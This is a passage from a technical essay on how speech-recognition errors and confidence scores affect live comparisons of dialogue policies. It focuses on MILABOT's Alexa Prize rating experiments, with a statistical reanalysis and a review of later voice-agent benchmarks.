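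In training, 54 AT&T employees held 311 conversations in which NJFun chose at random between two sensible actions wherever it had a choice. The reward was +1 if it searched its database for exactly the right activity, place and time, and −1 otherwise. The learned policy opened with "How may I help you?", asked narrower questions if that failed, and confirmed details mainly when confidence was low. The confidence level at which it stopped confirming depended on the detail and how the conversation had gone so far. Another 21 employees then tried the learned policy in 124 conversations.

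TOOT, which gave train times over the telephone, used the recogniser's confidence scores to detect conversations that were going badly. In *Predicting and Adapting to Poor Speech Recognition in a Spoken Dialogue System*, Litman and Pan (2000) compared two versions, each tried by six students who attempted four tasks apiece. Both versions began with open questions and no confirmation, and the fixed version kept to this throughout. The adaptive version checked recent confidence scores about every four utterances and became more cautious if it estimated that more than 3% of the utterances were misrecognised. With only four utterances to check, a single low score was enough to trigger the change. In one conversation, the recogniser turned "I need to find a train going to New York City" into "DC I don't care on Thursday". After two changes of strategy, TOOT was asking for one detail at a time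 and confirming each answer, and the caller got the right train.

A third experiment compared belief tracking with a system that kept a single best guess. In *Training and Evaluation of the HIS POMDP Dialogue System in Noise*, Gašić, Keizer and colleagues (2008) had 36 people look for bars, hotels and restaurants in an imaginary town while noise played in their headphones. The recogniser got about a third of the words wrong.

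| System | Comparison | Task success | Users' opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| NJFun | Random choices → learned policy | 52% → 64% (p = 0.059) | Would use it regularly: 2.87 → 2.72 out of 5 (p = 0.55) |
| TOOT | Fixed → adaptive | 23% → 65% (p = 0.01) | Satisfaction: 21.6 → 25.6 out of 40 (p = 0.20) |
| Tourist information | Best guess → belief tracking (both trained) | 66% → 79% | How natural it was: 3.42 → 3.41 out of 5 |

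In all three experiments, task success rose but users' opinions did not change significantly. NJFun's users found it no easier to use and were no more likely to say it understood them. TOOT's satisfaction scores rose by 4 points, but 12 users are too few to rule out chance. This matters for MILABOT because its developers were trying to raise ratings, and small talk has no task to complete. Gašić and colleagues found that people's opinions were only weakly related to measured success. They thought this was partly because people with an invented task were unsure what counted as success.

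None of the experiments isolates the effect of confidence. NJFun's random and learned policies received the same inputs, and the tourist systems differed in more than their use of confidence. NJFun's closest test compares the learned policy with a fixed one that always asked open questions and always confirmed the answers, whatever the confidence. Singh and colleagues estimated the fixed policy's average reward at 0.27, from the 11 training conversations that happened to follow it. They estimated 0.67 for the learned policy in the same way, but that figure is probably too high because they had used the training conversations to choose that policy. With new users, the learned policy averaged 0.27, the same as the estimate for the fixed policy.

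TOOT's fixed version was also a weak baseline, since it never confirmed individual answers, even with users it kept misunderstanding. In an earlier experiment, Litman and Pan found that a version that always led the conversation and always confirmed did as well as one whose strategy users could change by voice command. A system may therefore get much of the benefit of confidence scores by always being this cautious, though its conversations would be longer. This would work poorly for small talk, because few people would tolerate having to confirm every remark.

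### Clues that remain in the text

Even without confidence scores, a policy's inputs can contain signs of poor recognition. MILABOT's policies received averaged word embeddings of recent utterances, and a garbled transcript produces an unusual average. A very short transcript may also stand out, because an average of two word embeddings tends to be a longer vector than an average of ten, in which more of the differences cancel out. A user's "what?" would change the input for question words, and the average over the last six utterances could reflect a recent request for repetition.

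These inputs are proxy features, since they carry information about the hidden variable. Suppose that recognition is bad in 30% of turns, and that the user's next utterance is "what?" after 20% of the bad turns and 4% of the good ones. When a user says "what?", the probability that recognition was bad in the previous turn is

$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.20}{0.3 \times 0.20 + 0.7 \times 0.04} = 68\%.$$

This is a strong signal, but it reveals only a fifth of the bad turns, and it arrives after the system has answered, whereas a confidence score is available beforehand. Some mistakes, such as transcribing "Qing dynasty" as "first dynasty", can't be detected from the text until the user objects.

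Proxies can also reveal errors that the confidence score misses. In the TOOT conversation about New York, the caller said "no" and the recogniser returned "help" with a score high enough that TOOT accepted it as correct. TOOT replied, "You can say yes or no," and the caller said "no" again. A policy could learn from the text alone that such exchanges usually involve a recognition error.

In the earlier example, policy A was better at conversation and policy B was better at coping with doubtful transcripts. Hiding confidence cut B's average in badly recognised conversations from 2.8 stars to 2.0. If B can recover half of that loss by using proxies, it earns 2.4 stars in those conversations, and its live average is

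$$0.7 \times 3.4 + 0.3 \times 2.4 = 3.10.$$

B's rating is almost equal to A's 3.12, although A would lead by 0.20 stars under perfect recognition. If B recovered more than 58% of the loss, it would score higher than A in the live experiment.

Developers cannot remove all the proxies, because the policy needs the user's words to reply. If they have logged the confidence scores, they can measure the problem by training a separate model to predict the score from the policy's inputs. If the predictions are accurate, hiding the score from the policy has removed very little information. Poor predictions are less conclusive, because the inputs may still reveal errors that the score misses.

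### Hiding the score, sharing it or confining it

Hiding confidence from every policy suits researchers comparing training methods who want results that hold for other recognisers. It is easy to do, but participants may get a worse system. In the example, B's users lose 0.24 stars on average if B cannot use proxies.

A company that will keep its present recogniser has more reason to give every policy the recogniser's confidence score. The comparison may still be unfair to some training methods, because they may need more data than others to learn how to use the score. In the ticket simulation, the best-guess system had 11 possible states without confidence scores, 51 with two bands of confidence for each answer and 171 with three. A neural network has no such list of states, but it still needs examples of each kind of reply at different levels of confidence. The developers may also have to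 retrain the policy if they change the recogniser.

A policy that sees confidence levels may also change what it asks. In *ASR System Modeling for Automatic Evaluation and Optimization of Dialogue Systems*, Pietquin and Renals trained a policy for a simulated computer shop and gave it a high or low confidence level for each detail. The policy learned to ask how much memory the customer wanted rather than which brand, because the simulated recogniser was better at numbers. They also rewarded high confidence directly, so the preference may have come from the reward as much as from the policy's inputs.

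MILABOT's developers used the speech recogniser's confidence score only in a shared rule for asking users to repeat themselves when confidence was low. This protects users from the worst errors without giving any policy its own access to the score. Suppose such a rule raises both policies' averages in badly recognised conversations from 2.0 to 2.5 stars. A's live average is then 3.27 and B's is 3.13, both 0.15 higher than without the rule, so A's lead is unchanged.

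A shared rule does not affect all policies equally, though. A policy that invites long answers will trigger more requests to repeat, and its users may blame it for the interruptions. The rule also replaces the policy's reply in the turns with the lowest confidence, so the experiment cannot show how the policies would have handled those turns. A shared rule is a good choice when developers want a usable system during the comparison and the policies ask for similar kinds of answers.

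A research team that also has users to serve can give the policy it releases access to the recogniser's confidence score again, but that version needs its own live test. In the example, A beats B by 3.12 to 2.98 when neither sees the score, and B averages 3.22 with it. If A's training method also produced a policy that used the score well enough to earn 2.8 stars in badly recognised conversations, A would average 3.36 and still win. But A beats B's 3.22 only if the score raises A's average in those conversations from 2.0 to more than 2.33, and the comparison without the score cannot show whether it would.

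Keeping two versions of a system that tracks beliefs may take little extra work. Williams and colleagues' results suggest that developers could train one policy without confidence scores, compare it with others while the belief tracker ignores the scores, and then turn the scores on for release. This worked in short simulated conversations about tickets. Small talk is harder because it has no short list of goals to which a system could assign probabilities.

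### Recognition uncertainty in current voice agents

Many voice agents now use a large language model to decide what to do, and the model often doesn't receive recognition confidence, even though nobody chose to withhold it. A model that receives only a transcript has no explicit record of how doubtful each word was. Latif and colleagues conclude that such agents have largely abandoned the belief tracking and confirmation used in older dialogue systems. None of the nine existing agents they compared had a full mechanism for handling doubt about what the user had said. One, AudioToolAgent, had a partial mechanism, which checks the outputs of several audio models against each other.

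A developer can restore some of this information by attaching a confidence score to each word. *Pisets* (2026), which describes a speech recogniser for lectures and interviews, compares ways to calculate these scores from the probabilities Whisper assigns to pieces of words. Taking the lowest probability in a word worked about as well as multiplying the probabilities, and both worked better than averaging them. For a word in two pieces with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7, the three methods give 0.70, 0.63 and 0.80. All three can be misleading because Whisper divides probability between "cat" and "Cat", so a low score may reflect uncertainty only about the capital letter.

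Latif and colleagues propose a separate decision layer that chooses whether to act, wait, ask or stay silent. Its inputs include confidence in the words, whether the speech was meant for the agent, who was speaking, whether they had finished, and how risky the action is. In tests on recorded audio, an agent without the layer carried out 41% of the commands that were not meant for it. With the layer, it carried out 7% to 10% of them and still served 83% to 85% of genuine requests, assuming its clarifying questions succeeded. Information about who was speaking and to whom mattered most. Even a perfect transcript can lack this information, such as the fact that "Order more milk" came from a television.

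When a language model receives the audio directly, there may be no confidence score to withhold. The model could detect noise, hesitation or an unfamiliar accent from the sound, but it may not use these cues well. Latif and colleagues cite a test in which an audio model chose the right tool in 96% to 97% of ordinary cases. But when a different speaker gave the same command and the model should have stayed silent, it did so only 1% of the time.

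Developers could hide the sound by giving the model a transcript instead, but how much this changes its behavior depends on the model. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* measured how often audio models gave the same answers as systems that first transcribe the speech and then pass the text to the same language model, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Ultravox scored 0.93 when sorting news stories by topic and 0.75 when judging whether a review was positive, so replacing its audio with a transcript would probably change little on tasks like these. Qwen2-Audio scored only 0.54 on the reviews, so developers who gave it transcripts would be testing a system that behaves quite differently from the one they meant to study.

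Developers could also try to remove the information inside the model. The same study used a technique called LEACE, which deletes the patterns in a model's internal activity that a linear formula could use to predict a given property. It does this while the model runs. The study deleted information about the text and, as a control, about pitch and loudness. It had to do this in all the layers under study at once, because the model might otherwise have recovered the information from a layer left intact. A developer could run a separate recogniser on the same audio and use LEACE to delete whatever predicts the recogniser's confidence score. But LEACE removes only what a linear formula can detect, and noise also changes which words the model recognises. Removing every trace of bad recognition would therefore mean removing some of the words, which the study found the model needs for its answers.

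Audio models still need protection from noise. With loud background chatter, the study's strongest two-stage system lost between 0.5 and 4.2 percentage points of accuracy on tasks that depend only on the words, while the audio models lost between 3.9 and 12.7 points on two of those tasks. Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older Google model, went from 2.0 points ahead of the two-stage system at judging reviews to 5.6 points behind. Developers who compare policies built on audio models could therefore run a separate recogniser alongside them and use its confidence only to decide when to ask users to repeat themselves, with the same rule for every policy.

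## Running and reading the live experiment

MILABOT's developers ran three live experiments between July 29 and August 21, 2017, and didn't give any policy the speech recognizer's confidence scores. One policy clearly won the first experiment, but over all three it did no better than the closest competing policy. Recognition errors could still have influenced these results, because a policy can affect how clearly its users speak and which of them stay to give a rating.

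### Three tests in four weeks

Ram and colleagues explain that Amazon connected each Alexa user to one of the competing systems at random, without naming it. MILABOT then assigned each user it received to one of the policies under test, also at random. Serban and colleagues ran all the policies in a test at the same time so that each would get a similar mix of users at every hour and on every day of the week.

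They also discarded ratings from anyone who had rated MILABOT before, since people who come back may have liked it the first time or have more free time than most. Results from Iris, a socialbot in the 2018 competition, suggest this was wise. *Advancing the State of the Art in Open Domain Dialog Systems* (Khatri, Pan and colleagues, 2018) reports that a version of Iris with personalised topic suggestions averaged 4.02 stars from returning users and 3.22 from new ones. A version without personalisation averaged 2.80 from returning users (only 52) and 3.65 from new ones. Mixing the two groups could have changed which version looked better.

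MILABOT's first test ran from July 29 to August 6 and compared six policies. After the exclusions, the team had over a thousand ratings, about 200 for each policy.

| Policy | How the team made it | Average rating | Q-learning's lead | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning AMT | Practice in simulated conversations | 3.15 ± 0.20 | | |
| Evibot + Alicebot | Rules written by hand | 2.86 ± 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.028 |
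| Off-policy REINFORCE | Reinforcement learning from users' ratings | 2.86 ± 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.025 |
| Off-policy REINFORCE Learned Reward | Reinforcement learning from the reward model | 2.84 ± 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.023 |
| Supervised AMT | Mechanical Turk labels | 2.80 ± 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.009 |
| Supervised Learned Reward | Fitted to the reward model's predictions | 2.74 ± 0.21 | 0.41 | 0.003 |

The ± figures are 95% confidence intervals, and the p-values are approximations calculated from them. Each p-value is the chance of a lead at least as large as the observed one if the two policies were equally good. All five are below 0.05, consistent with the team's report that Q-learning AMT was significantly better than every other policy.

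But with five comparisons, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 could be as high as 25% even if Q-learning AMT were no better than any of the other policies. Holm's method, a standard correction, compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 ÷ 5, the next with 0.05 ÷ 4 and so on, and stops at the first p-value that is not below its threshold. Here 0.003 is below 0.01 and 0.009 is below 0.0125, but 0.023 is above 0.0167, so only the leads over the two lowest-rated policies remain significant.

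Even this overstates the evidence, because the team used a one-tailed test, which tests only whether Q-learning AMT is better. Before the experiment they had three favourites (Q-learning AMT, Supervised AMT and Off-policy REINFORCE), so another policy could just as well have done best. Two-tailed tests double the p-values, leaving only the lead over Supervised Learned Reward significant. The lead over the hand-written baseline, which matters most for the claim that learning helped, has a two-tailed p-value of about 0.056 before any correction.

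Serban and colleagues also compared the 3.15 with the semi-final average for all teams, which was 2.92. This comparison somewhat overstates MILABOT's advantage, because the best of six noisy results is usually partly due to luck.

### The follow-up tests

The team then tested Q-learning AMT against Off-policy REINFORCE twice more.

| Dates (2017) | Ratings per policy | REINFORCE | Q-learning | Q-learning's lead |
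|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 29 – August 6 | About 200 | 2.86 | 3.15 | 0.29 ± 0.29 |
| August 6 – 15 | About 600 | 3.06 | 2.92 | −0.14 ± 0.17 |
| August 15 – 21 | About 300 | 3.03 | 3.06 | 0.03 ± 0.25 |

(For the middle test, Serban and colleagues give a total of about 800 ratings but also about 600 per policy, which cannot both be right. The narrow confidence intervals fit the larger figure better, if ratings varied as much as they had in the first test.)

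Neither follow-up found a significant difference. In the second, Q-learning AMT led by 0.03 with a margin of error of 0.25, which is no evidence for the conclusion Serban and colleagues draw from it, that Q-learning AMT is the better policy overall. The average of the three leads, weighted by precision, is −0.01 ± 0.13. On this evidence, users liked the two policies about equally.

The three leads differ slightly more than chance would usually produce (p is about 0.04). Serban and colleagues think the users had changed. Many children were on holiday during the first test, while more users in the later tests were adults who had tried other socialbots and expected more. Q-learning AMT took more risks, giving specific replies from sources such as newspaper comments, while Off-policy REINFORCE relied heavily on Alicebot's safe templates. Children may forgive a risky reply that fails. A change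 in users would probably also change how often the recogniser failed, but nobody can separate the two explanations without error figures for each test.

### What random assignment balances

Random assignment makes noisy rooms, strong accents and poorly placed microphones about equally common among the users of every policy. If the recogniser does badly with 30% of users, the share of such users in two groups of 200 will typically differ by four or five percentage points by chance. Policy A in the earlier example averages 3.6 stars when recognition is good and 2.0 when it is bad, so a difference of that size would move its overall average by about 0.07 stars. The confidence intervals already allow for this chance variation.

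What the policy does to the conversation afterwards is another matter. Policy C in the earlier example lost to A because its open questions drew long answers that the recogniser often got wrong. The reverse can also happen. Suppose that policy D asks closed questions, such as "Do you prefer cats or dogs?", and that the recogniser transcribes only 10% of its conversations badly, compared with 30% of A's. D is a duller conversationalist than A. It earns 3.4 stars when recognition is good and, like A, 2.0 when it is bad. Its live average is

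$$0.9 \times 3.4 + 0.1 \times 2.0 = 3.26,$$

which beats A's 3.12, although A would win by 0.2 stars under perfect recognition. D does this without receiving recognition confidence, so hiding the score makes no difference.

MILABOT's logs contain some indirect evidence on whether its policies differed in this way. In the first test, Serban and colleagues measured how specific users' utterances were by counting noun phrases. The averages ranged only from 0.55 per utterance for the hand-written baseline to 0.62 for Supervised AMT, with Q-learning AMT at 0.58. If one policy had drawn one-word answers and another had drawn stories, the gap would probably have been wider. The measure is crude, however, because the team counted the phrases in the speech recogniser's transcripts, where dropped or garbled words change the count.

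A policy may also affect recognition through the topics it raises. Initiatorbot chose its opening question at random from a set of 40, so the team could compare the questions fairly. With the two leading policies, conversations averaged 2.91 stars when Initiatorbot asked about news or politics and 3.17 when it asked about animals, food or movies. The difference of 0.26 is nearly as large as Q-learning AMT's lead in the first test.

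Serban and colleagues' own explanation, that many of the users seemed to be children or teenagers, fits better than recognition errors. Recognition errors are a possible reason because talk about the news is full of names, and a misheard name can ruin a conversation. In a typical example from *Offline and Online Satisfaction Prediction in Open-Domain Conversational Systems* (2020), the recogniser failed on "Brad Pitt" after three good turns about travel, and the system recommended a local bakery. The user asked why it had suggested a bakery instead of movies, and from then on the system could not follow the conversation. But movies are also full of names, and questions about them did well.

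A developer who worries about recognition might be tempted to compare only the conversations in which it went well. This can introduce a new bias, because the policies influence which conversations those are. Suppose that D is in fact just as good a conversationalist as A. The 70% of users whom the recogniser understands under either policy give both of them 3.6 stars. Another 20%, in noisier rooms, are intelligible only when they answer D's closed questions, and they give it 3.0 because the noise still bothers them. Among well-recognised conversations, A averages 3.6, but D averages

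$$\frac{0.7 \times 3.6 + 0.2 \times 3.0}{0.9} = 3.47.$$

D looks worse only because it managed to hold a conversation with people whom A could not understand.

### Missing ratings

Many users never gave a rating. *Neural Response Ranking for Social Conversation* (Shalyminov, Dušek and Lemon, 2018) reports that users rated fewer than half of the more than 200,000 conversations it used from another system in the 2017 competition. Serban and colleagues left unrated conversations out of the live tests, as they had when fitting the reward model, which created the same risk of bias.

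Some missing ratings are harmless. Shalyminov and colleagues note that conversations of fewer than three turns often began when someone set off the chatbot by accident, which should happen equally often under every policy. Other missing ratings result from recognition errors. *Slugbot* (2018), which describes another 2017 competitor, reports that the device became more likely to mistake a short reply for a request to stop as a conversation went on. A policy like D, which invites short replies, might therefore lose more of its users this way, and users who have just been cut off may not want to rate the system.

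If badly recognised users rate less often, the observed averages give them too little weight. Suppose that they rate half as often as other users. In the earlier example, B receives recognition confidence and earns 3.4 stars when recognition is good and 2.8 when it is bad. The observed averages are then

$$\text{A: } \frac{0.7 \times 3.6 + 0.15 \times 2.0}{0.85} = 3.32$$

$$\text{B: } \frac{0.7 \times 3.4 + 0.15 \times 2.8}{0.85} = 3.29$$

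B averages 3.22 stars over all users and A averages 3.12, but A has the higher average among users who leave ratings. This reversal occurs whenever users whose speech is badly recognised are less than 58% as likely to leave a rating as other users. D's lead over A also shrinks, from 0.14 stars over all users to 0.01 among those who leave ratings.

In this example the missing ratings happen to push the result towards the ranking under perfect recognition, where A is better than B. A developer can't count on this, because the policies themselves may affect who gives a rating. A policy that drives its unhappiest users away before they rate it will look better than one that keeps them talking. With half of the ratings missing for both Q-learning AMT and the hand-written baseline, Q-learning's lead of 0.29 stars would disappear if its users who gave no rating were, on average, 0.29 stars less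 satisfied than the baseline's.

The share of conversations that ended with a rating would help a reader judge this risk. With random assignment, any difference in that share between policies, beyond chance, must come from the policies. Serban and colleagues report only round numbers of ratings, and the numbers for the middle test conflict.

Outside judges could rate every conversation, including those that users leave unrated, but they are poor at guessing what users thought. In *Speech Sentiment and Customer Satisfaction Estimation in Socialbot Conversations* (Kim, Levy and Liu, 2020), annotators listened to 929 Alexa Prize conversations and estimated each user's satisfaction. Their estimates had a rank correlation of only 0.22 with the users' own ratings. *Large-scale Hybrid Approach for Predicting User Satisfaction with Conversational Agents* (Park, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) describes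 a compromise that Amazon developed for Alexa as a whole. It combines users' direct feedback with predictions from two models, one trained on such feedback and the other on annotators' judgements. But a model trained on feedback from the users who give it may be wrong about those who don't, especially if recognition errors are why they don't.

### Misheard ratings

Users gave their ratings aloud, so the recogniser could get those wrong too. Ram and colleagues explain that Amazon used a recogniser tuned for ratings, and later added support for answers such as "three and a half", which many users preferred to whole numbers. During the semi-finals, people also transcribed every rating to check it. MILABOT's first two tests fell within that period, but the third began as the semi-finals ended, so its ratings were not checked this way.

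Errors in the recorded ratings have little effect if they are equally common for all users. If 5% of recorded ratings were unrelated to what users had said, a true gap of 0.29 stars would shrink to about 0.28. But the recogniser is more likely to get ratings wrong for users it has misheard all along. Suppose it gets 20% of their ratings wrong and the wrong values average 3 stars. In badly recognised conversations, A's recorded average would rise from 2.0 to 2.2, while B's would rise only from 2.8 to 2.84. B's live lead over A would then fall from 0.10 stars to 0.05.

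### How much recognition could explain

The rank correlation between recognition confidence and ratings allows a rough estimate of how much of Q-learning AMT's lead could have come from clearer speech. This correlation was only 0.05 to 0.09 in the team's preliminary study.

Almost every measure correlates weakly with these ratings. Shalyminov and colleagues found correlations of 0.11 with conversation length, 0.11 with the amount of explicit praise from the user and 0.04 with the amount of explicit criticism. The best single predictor that Kim and colleagues tested was how satisfied the user sounded to annotators, with a correlation of 0.28. A correlation of 0.09 from an automatic score is therefore respectable, and Serban and colleagues had some reason to call recognition important.

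To see what it implies, suppose that ratings rise steadily with confidence. If two policies' average confidence differs by $d$ standard deviations, their average ratings should differ by $r \times d$ standard deviations, where $r$ is the correlation. Ratings in the first test had a standard deviation of about 1.45 stars, so the lead of 0.29 over the baseline is 0.20 standard deviations. For confidence to account for all of it,

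$$d = \frac{0.29 / 1.45}{0.09} = 2.2.$$

With a correlation of 0.05, $d$ would be 4. Even a $d$ of 2.2 would mean that the average Q-learning conversation had higher confidence than about 98% of baseline conversations. A difference that large is hard to believe when both policies used the same recogniser and their users were drawn at random from the same population.

But confidence is only a rough guide to recognition quality, and this weakens its correlation with ratings. Suppose that confidence has a correlation of 0.3 with true quality and is related to ratings only through it. The correlation between quality and ratings is then 0.09 ÷ 0.3 = 0.3, and the required difference in quality is

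$$d = \frac{0.29 / 1.45}{0.3} = 0.67.$$

A difference of 0.67 standard deviations in recognition quality is still large. If recognition is simply good or bad, and bad in 30% of conversations, that difference is about 31 percentage points, so Q-learning AMT would have had to eliminate bad recognition altogether for this to explain its whole lead. A more believable difference of 10 points would account for about 0.1 stars, or a third of the lead.

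Two changes to the inputs would each raise the required difference from 0.67 standard deviations. Kuhn and colleagues' results suggest that, within a single recogniser, confidence can track quality more closely than assumed above. At a correlation of 0.6, the required difference doubles to 1.3. Ratings also varied less in the conversations on which the team tested the reward model, and using their standard deviation of about 1.0 would raise the required difference to 0.97.

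The estimate assumes that the correlation is causal, but people in noisy rooms may give low ratings partly because they are distracted, in which case recognition matters less than estimated. However, if the users who suffered most from errors left without rating, the correlation among those who stayed is too low, which makes the estimate too low as well. The estimate also treats a rank correlation as an ordinary one and assumes that the preliminary study's conversations resembled those in the live test.

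It also covers only differences in how often recognition failed. One policy could face as many errors as another but handle them better. Q-learning AMT would have had to score almost a full star higher than the baseline in badly recognised conversations, which were 30% of the total, to gain 0.29 stars overall this way. In the invented example, B gains only 0.8 stars over A in such conversations, even with the confidence score to help it. So better handling of errors probably does not explain the whole lead either, though together with clearer speech it might explain a good part.

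The team could have tested the first possibility by comparing the recogniser's average confidence across policies. If quality and confidence correlate at 0.3, a difference of 0.67 standard deviations in quality would appear as a difference of about 0.2 standard deviations in confidence. With 200 rated conversations per policy, a standard test would detect this about half the time. The recogniser also scores unrated conversations, so the team would have had at least twice as many to compare, which raises the chance of detection to about 80%. Serban and colleagues published each policy's average rating, conversation length and share of positive and negative user utterances, but not its average confidence.

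### Errors and ratings in later competitions

The most detailed later study of unclear speech used conversations with Chirpy Cardinal, Stanford's system in the 2019–20 competition. In *Understanding and predicting user dissatisfaction in a neural generative chatbot*, See and Manning (2021) examined 100 random turns in which a small neural network generated the reply. In 22 of them, the user's last utterance was unclear because of recognition errors, background noise, a slip of the tongue or ambiguity. The network often responded as if the user had said something more predictable.

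Replies often contained errors even when the user spoke clearly. Overall, 53 of the 100 turns had an error in the reply. The rate was 46% in the 69 turns where the user was clear and not already dissatisfied, compared with 68% in the other 31. Today's much larger language models would presumably make fewer errors in response to clear speech, so recognition could account for a greater share of the errors that remain.

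Users also expressed immediate dissatisfaction after only 8 of the 53 errors. This limits what we can learn from MILABOT's counts of negative utterances, which were lowest for Q-learning AMT in the first test, at 5.4%. *Building A User-Centric and Content-Driven Socialbot* reviews research that likewise found very little correlation between the share of negative user turns and ratings. In See and Manning's data, unclear speech did make one kind of complaint more common, that the bot had misheard or ignored the user. A developer could count these complaints separately for each policy.

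Some ways of generating replies are more sensitive to recognition errors than others. *Further Advances in Open Domain Dialog Systems in the Third Alexa Prize* (Gabriel, Liu and colleagues) reports that Amazon's researchers added real and simulated errors to written conversations and found their GPT-based models very sensitive to them. They then trained the models on simulated errors to make them more robust. This supports Serban and colleagues' suspicion that errors affected some policies more than others. Errors will hurt a policy more if it often picks replies from a response model that is sensitive to them, even if they occur no more often than with other policies.

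Other teams' systems used the confidence scores. Khatri and colleagues report that Iris and Slugbot asked for clarification when confidence was low, and warn that too many such requests annoy users. Gunrock, from the 2018 competition, tried to avoid asking by searching a database on the current topic for phrases that sounded similar to a low-confidence word and substituting one. The paper doesn't report ratings with and without these features, so how much they helped is unknown.

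Ratings rose as Amazon's recogniser improved, but so much else changed that the trend is weak evidence of recognition's effect on them. During the 2017 competition, the word error rate fell by nearly a third and the average rating across all the systems rose from 2.76 to 3.16, according to *On Evaluating and Comparing Open Domain Dialog Systems*. The teams were rebuilding their systems throughout. By the 2018 competition, the error rate had fallen by another 30%, and ratings were 10% higher than in 2017 across all systems but only 5% higher among the finalists. Teams in 2018 also had a new toolkit from Amazon and could read about the previous year's methods, and users expected more.

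To allow for such changes, Amazon sent a small share of its 2018 users to the 2017 winner, with its data updated. Every 2018 finalist scored higher than the old winner, and the best scored more than 5% higher. All of them used the same speech recogniser at the same time, so a better recogniser cannot explain the newer systems' lead, although those systems may have asked questions that were easier to answer clearly.

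Amazon did the same with the 2018 winner in the next competition. The system averaged 3.56 stars in a week of June 2020. No system had averaged more than 3.41 over the 2018 semi-finals, so the winner's rating seems to have risen by at least 0.15 stars. The rise may be partly due to a better recogniser, but the fresh data, different users, and any improvements its developers made between the semi-finals and the end of the 2018 competition may also have contributed.

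## Designs that separate recognition from dialogue behaviour

MILABOT's live experiments measured which policy users preferred with the recogniser's existing errors. Researchers can learn how the policies would compare with fewer errors by removing the errors, simulating them, adding more, or adjusting for them afterwards. These designs estimate different quantities, so the ranking of policies can differ between them.

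### Typed conversation

The most direct way to remove recognition errors is to let people type. Researchers randomly assign each participant to a policy, and the participant chats with it and rates the conversation at the end. Serban and colleagues planned a test like this on Mechanical Turk after their live experiments. It would also have removed turn-taking errors, such as the system talking over a user who has not finished.

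They do not appear to have run it. Serban, Sankar and colleagues (2018), in *The Bottleneck Simulator*, report the same three live tests, plus two checks that needed no users. In one check, each policy chose among replies that Mechanical Turk workers had already scored from 1 to 5. The hand-written baseline averaged 2.25. Almost all the learned policies averaged exactly 2.63, because the check used only the part of the network they shared. The workers had also read transcripts of spoken conversations, so the recognition errors were still present.

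A typed test estimates satisfaction among people who type. This approximates satisfaction under perfect recognition only if typing changes nothing else, but typing may well change who takes part. Mechanical Turk workers are adults, whereas many of MILABOT's Alexa users seemed to be children, so a typed test could have favoured the cautious Off-policy REINFORCE over the riskier Q-learning AMT for reasons unrelated to recognition.

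Researchers can avoid this problem by recruiting everyone from one pool and randomly assigning each person both a policy and whether to speak or type. In the earlier example, policy B, which uses the confidence score, would lead by 0.10 stars among people who speak, and policy A would lead by 0.20 among people who type. If people enjoy typing less than speaking, both policies' typed averages fall, but A's lead in the typed group stays the same.

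However, random assignment cannot correct for changes in what people say. In *Talk2Agent*, Chiba, Sun and colleagues (2026) took 60 written instructions for a computer-using agent and had a language model reword them as someone might say them aloud. The agent scored 40.75% with the original wording and 36.39% with the spoken wording, both given as error-free text. With only three rounds of runs, that difference could be chance. When the agent instead received the Parakeet recogniser's transcripts of synthetic speech, it scored 24.20%. A researcher who compared only the original text with the transcripts would attribute the whole 16.6-point loss to recognition, when about a quarter of it may come from the wording.

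Typing can also change how people reply in small talk. They may type "fine" in answer to a question they would have answered aloud with a story, and a policy that is good at following up on stories then loses its advantage. Researchers could keep the spoken wording by having a person instead of the recogniser transcribe users' speech, but users would wait longer for each reply.

### The same tasks in text and speech

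Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 make similar comparisons on a larger scale, mostly with simulated users. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) turns 278 customer-service tasks from an existing text benchmark into telephone calls. An agent completes a task if it leaves the company's database in the right state and tells the caller what it should. GPT-5 completed 85% of the tasks in text. Voice agents from Google, OpenAI and xAI completed between 31% and 51% with clear American speech, and between 26% and 38% with noise, varied accents and interruptions.

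These gaps don't measure the effect of recognition errors, because the text and voice agents were different models. GPT-4.1, a weaker text model, completed only 54% of tasks, barely more than the best voice agent did with clear speech.

A fairer comparison keeps the language model the same. *Jarvis* (2026), which describes a voice assistant, includes leaderboard results for a pipeline that puts a recogniser in front of GPT-4.1. The leaderboard uses the noisy, accented calls.

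| Type of task | GPT-4.1 with text | GPT-4.1 behind a recogniser |
|---|---|---|
| Retail | 76% | 29% |
| Airline | 53% | 48% |
| Telecom | 34% | 17% |

Retail went from the easiest task type to the second easiest. Ray and colleagues note that retail tasks rely heavily on names, email addresses and order numbers, which speech systems often get wrong. Even in retail, recognition errors explain only part of this drop, because the pipeline also had to handle interruptions.

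The voice results date quickly. Sierra's *τ-voice* reports that the best score rose from 30% to 67% in about eight months, and *Jarvis* lists a newer system at 81.7%. That system combines GPT Live 1 with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* explains that the voice model can hand reasoning and tool calls to a text model. The 81.7% score is close to GPT-5's 85% in text, but GPT-6 Astra is newer and might score higher than GPT-5 in text.

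When comparing policies, whether speech input changes their ranking matters more than how much it lowers their scores. *Talk2Agent* provides the clearest test because two agents worked from the same recordings of human speakers and the same recogniser. On 351 desktop tasks, an agent based on Gemini fell from 61.8% with text to 56.3% with transcripts, and one based on Qwen fell from 41.7% to 36.7%. Recognition lowered both scores by about five points and left Gemini's lead almost unchanged. But Gemini started 20 points ahead, so this result is only weak evidence about close comparisons like MILABOT's.

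*IHBench* (Salimi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models recover when a caller interrupts them. It ran 15 configurations on both audio and transcripts, and a language model judged each reply against one from a fixed baseline. The six Gemini configurations did equally well with audio and transcripts, but the nine open-weight configurations had win rates about 8 percentage points lower with audio. A text-only test would therefore make the open-weight models look about 7 points closer to Gemini than they are when callers speak.

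In *τ-Voice*, the ranking of voice agents changed with the type of difficulty added. On retail tasks with clear speech, xAI's agent completed 48% and Google's 45%, a difference that chance could easily explain. When Ray and colleagues added only accents, xAI's agent fell to 30%, while Google's barely changed, at 44%. With accents, noise and interruptions together, xAI's agent was ahead again, at 39% to 30%. The accents came from synthetic voices, so real speakers might produce a different order.

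None of these benchmarks include people's own reports of satisfaction. They show that speech can change which system completes more tasks, but not whether it changes which one people prefer.

### Simulated recognition errors

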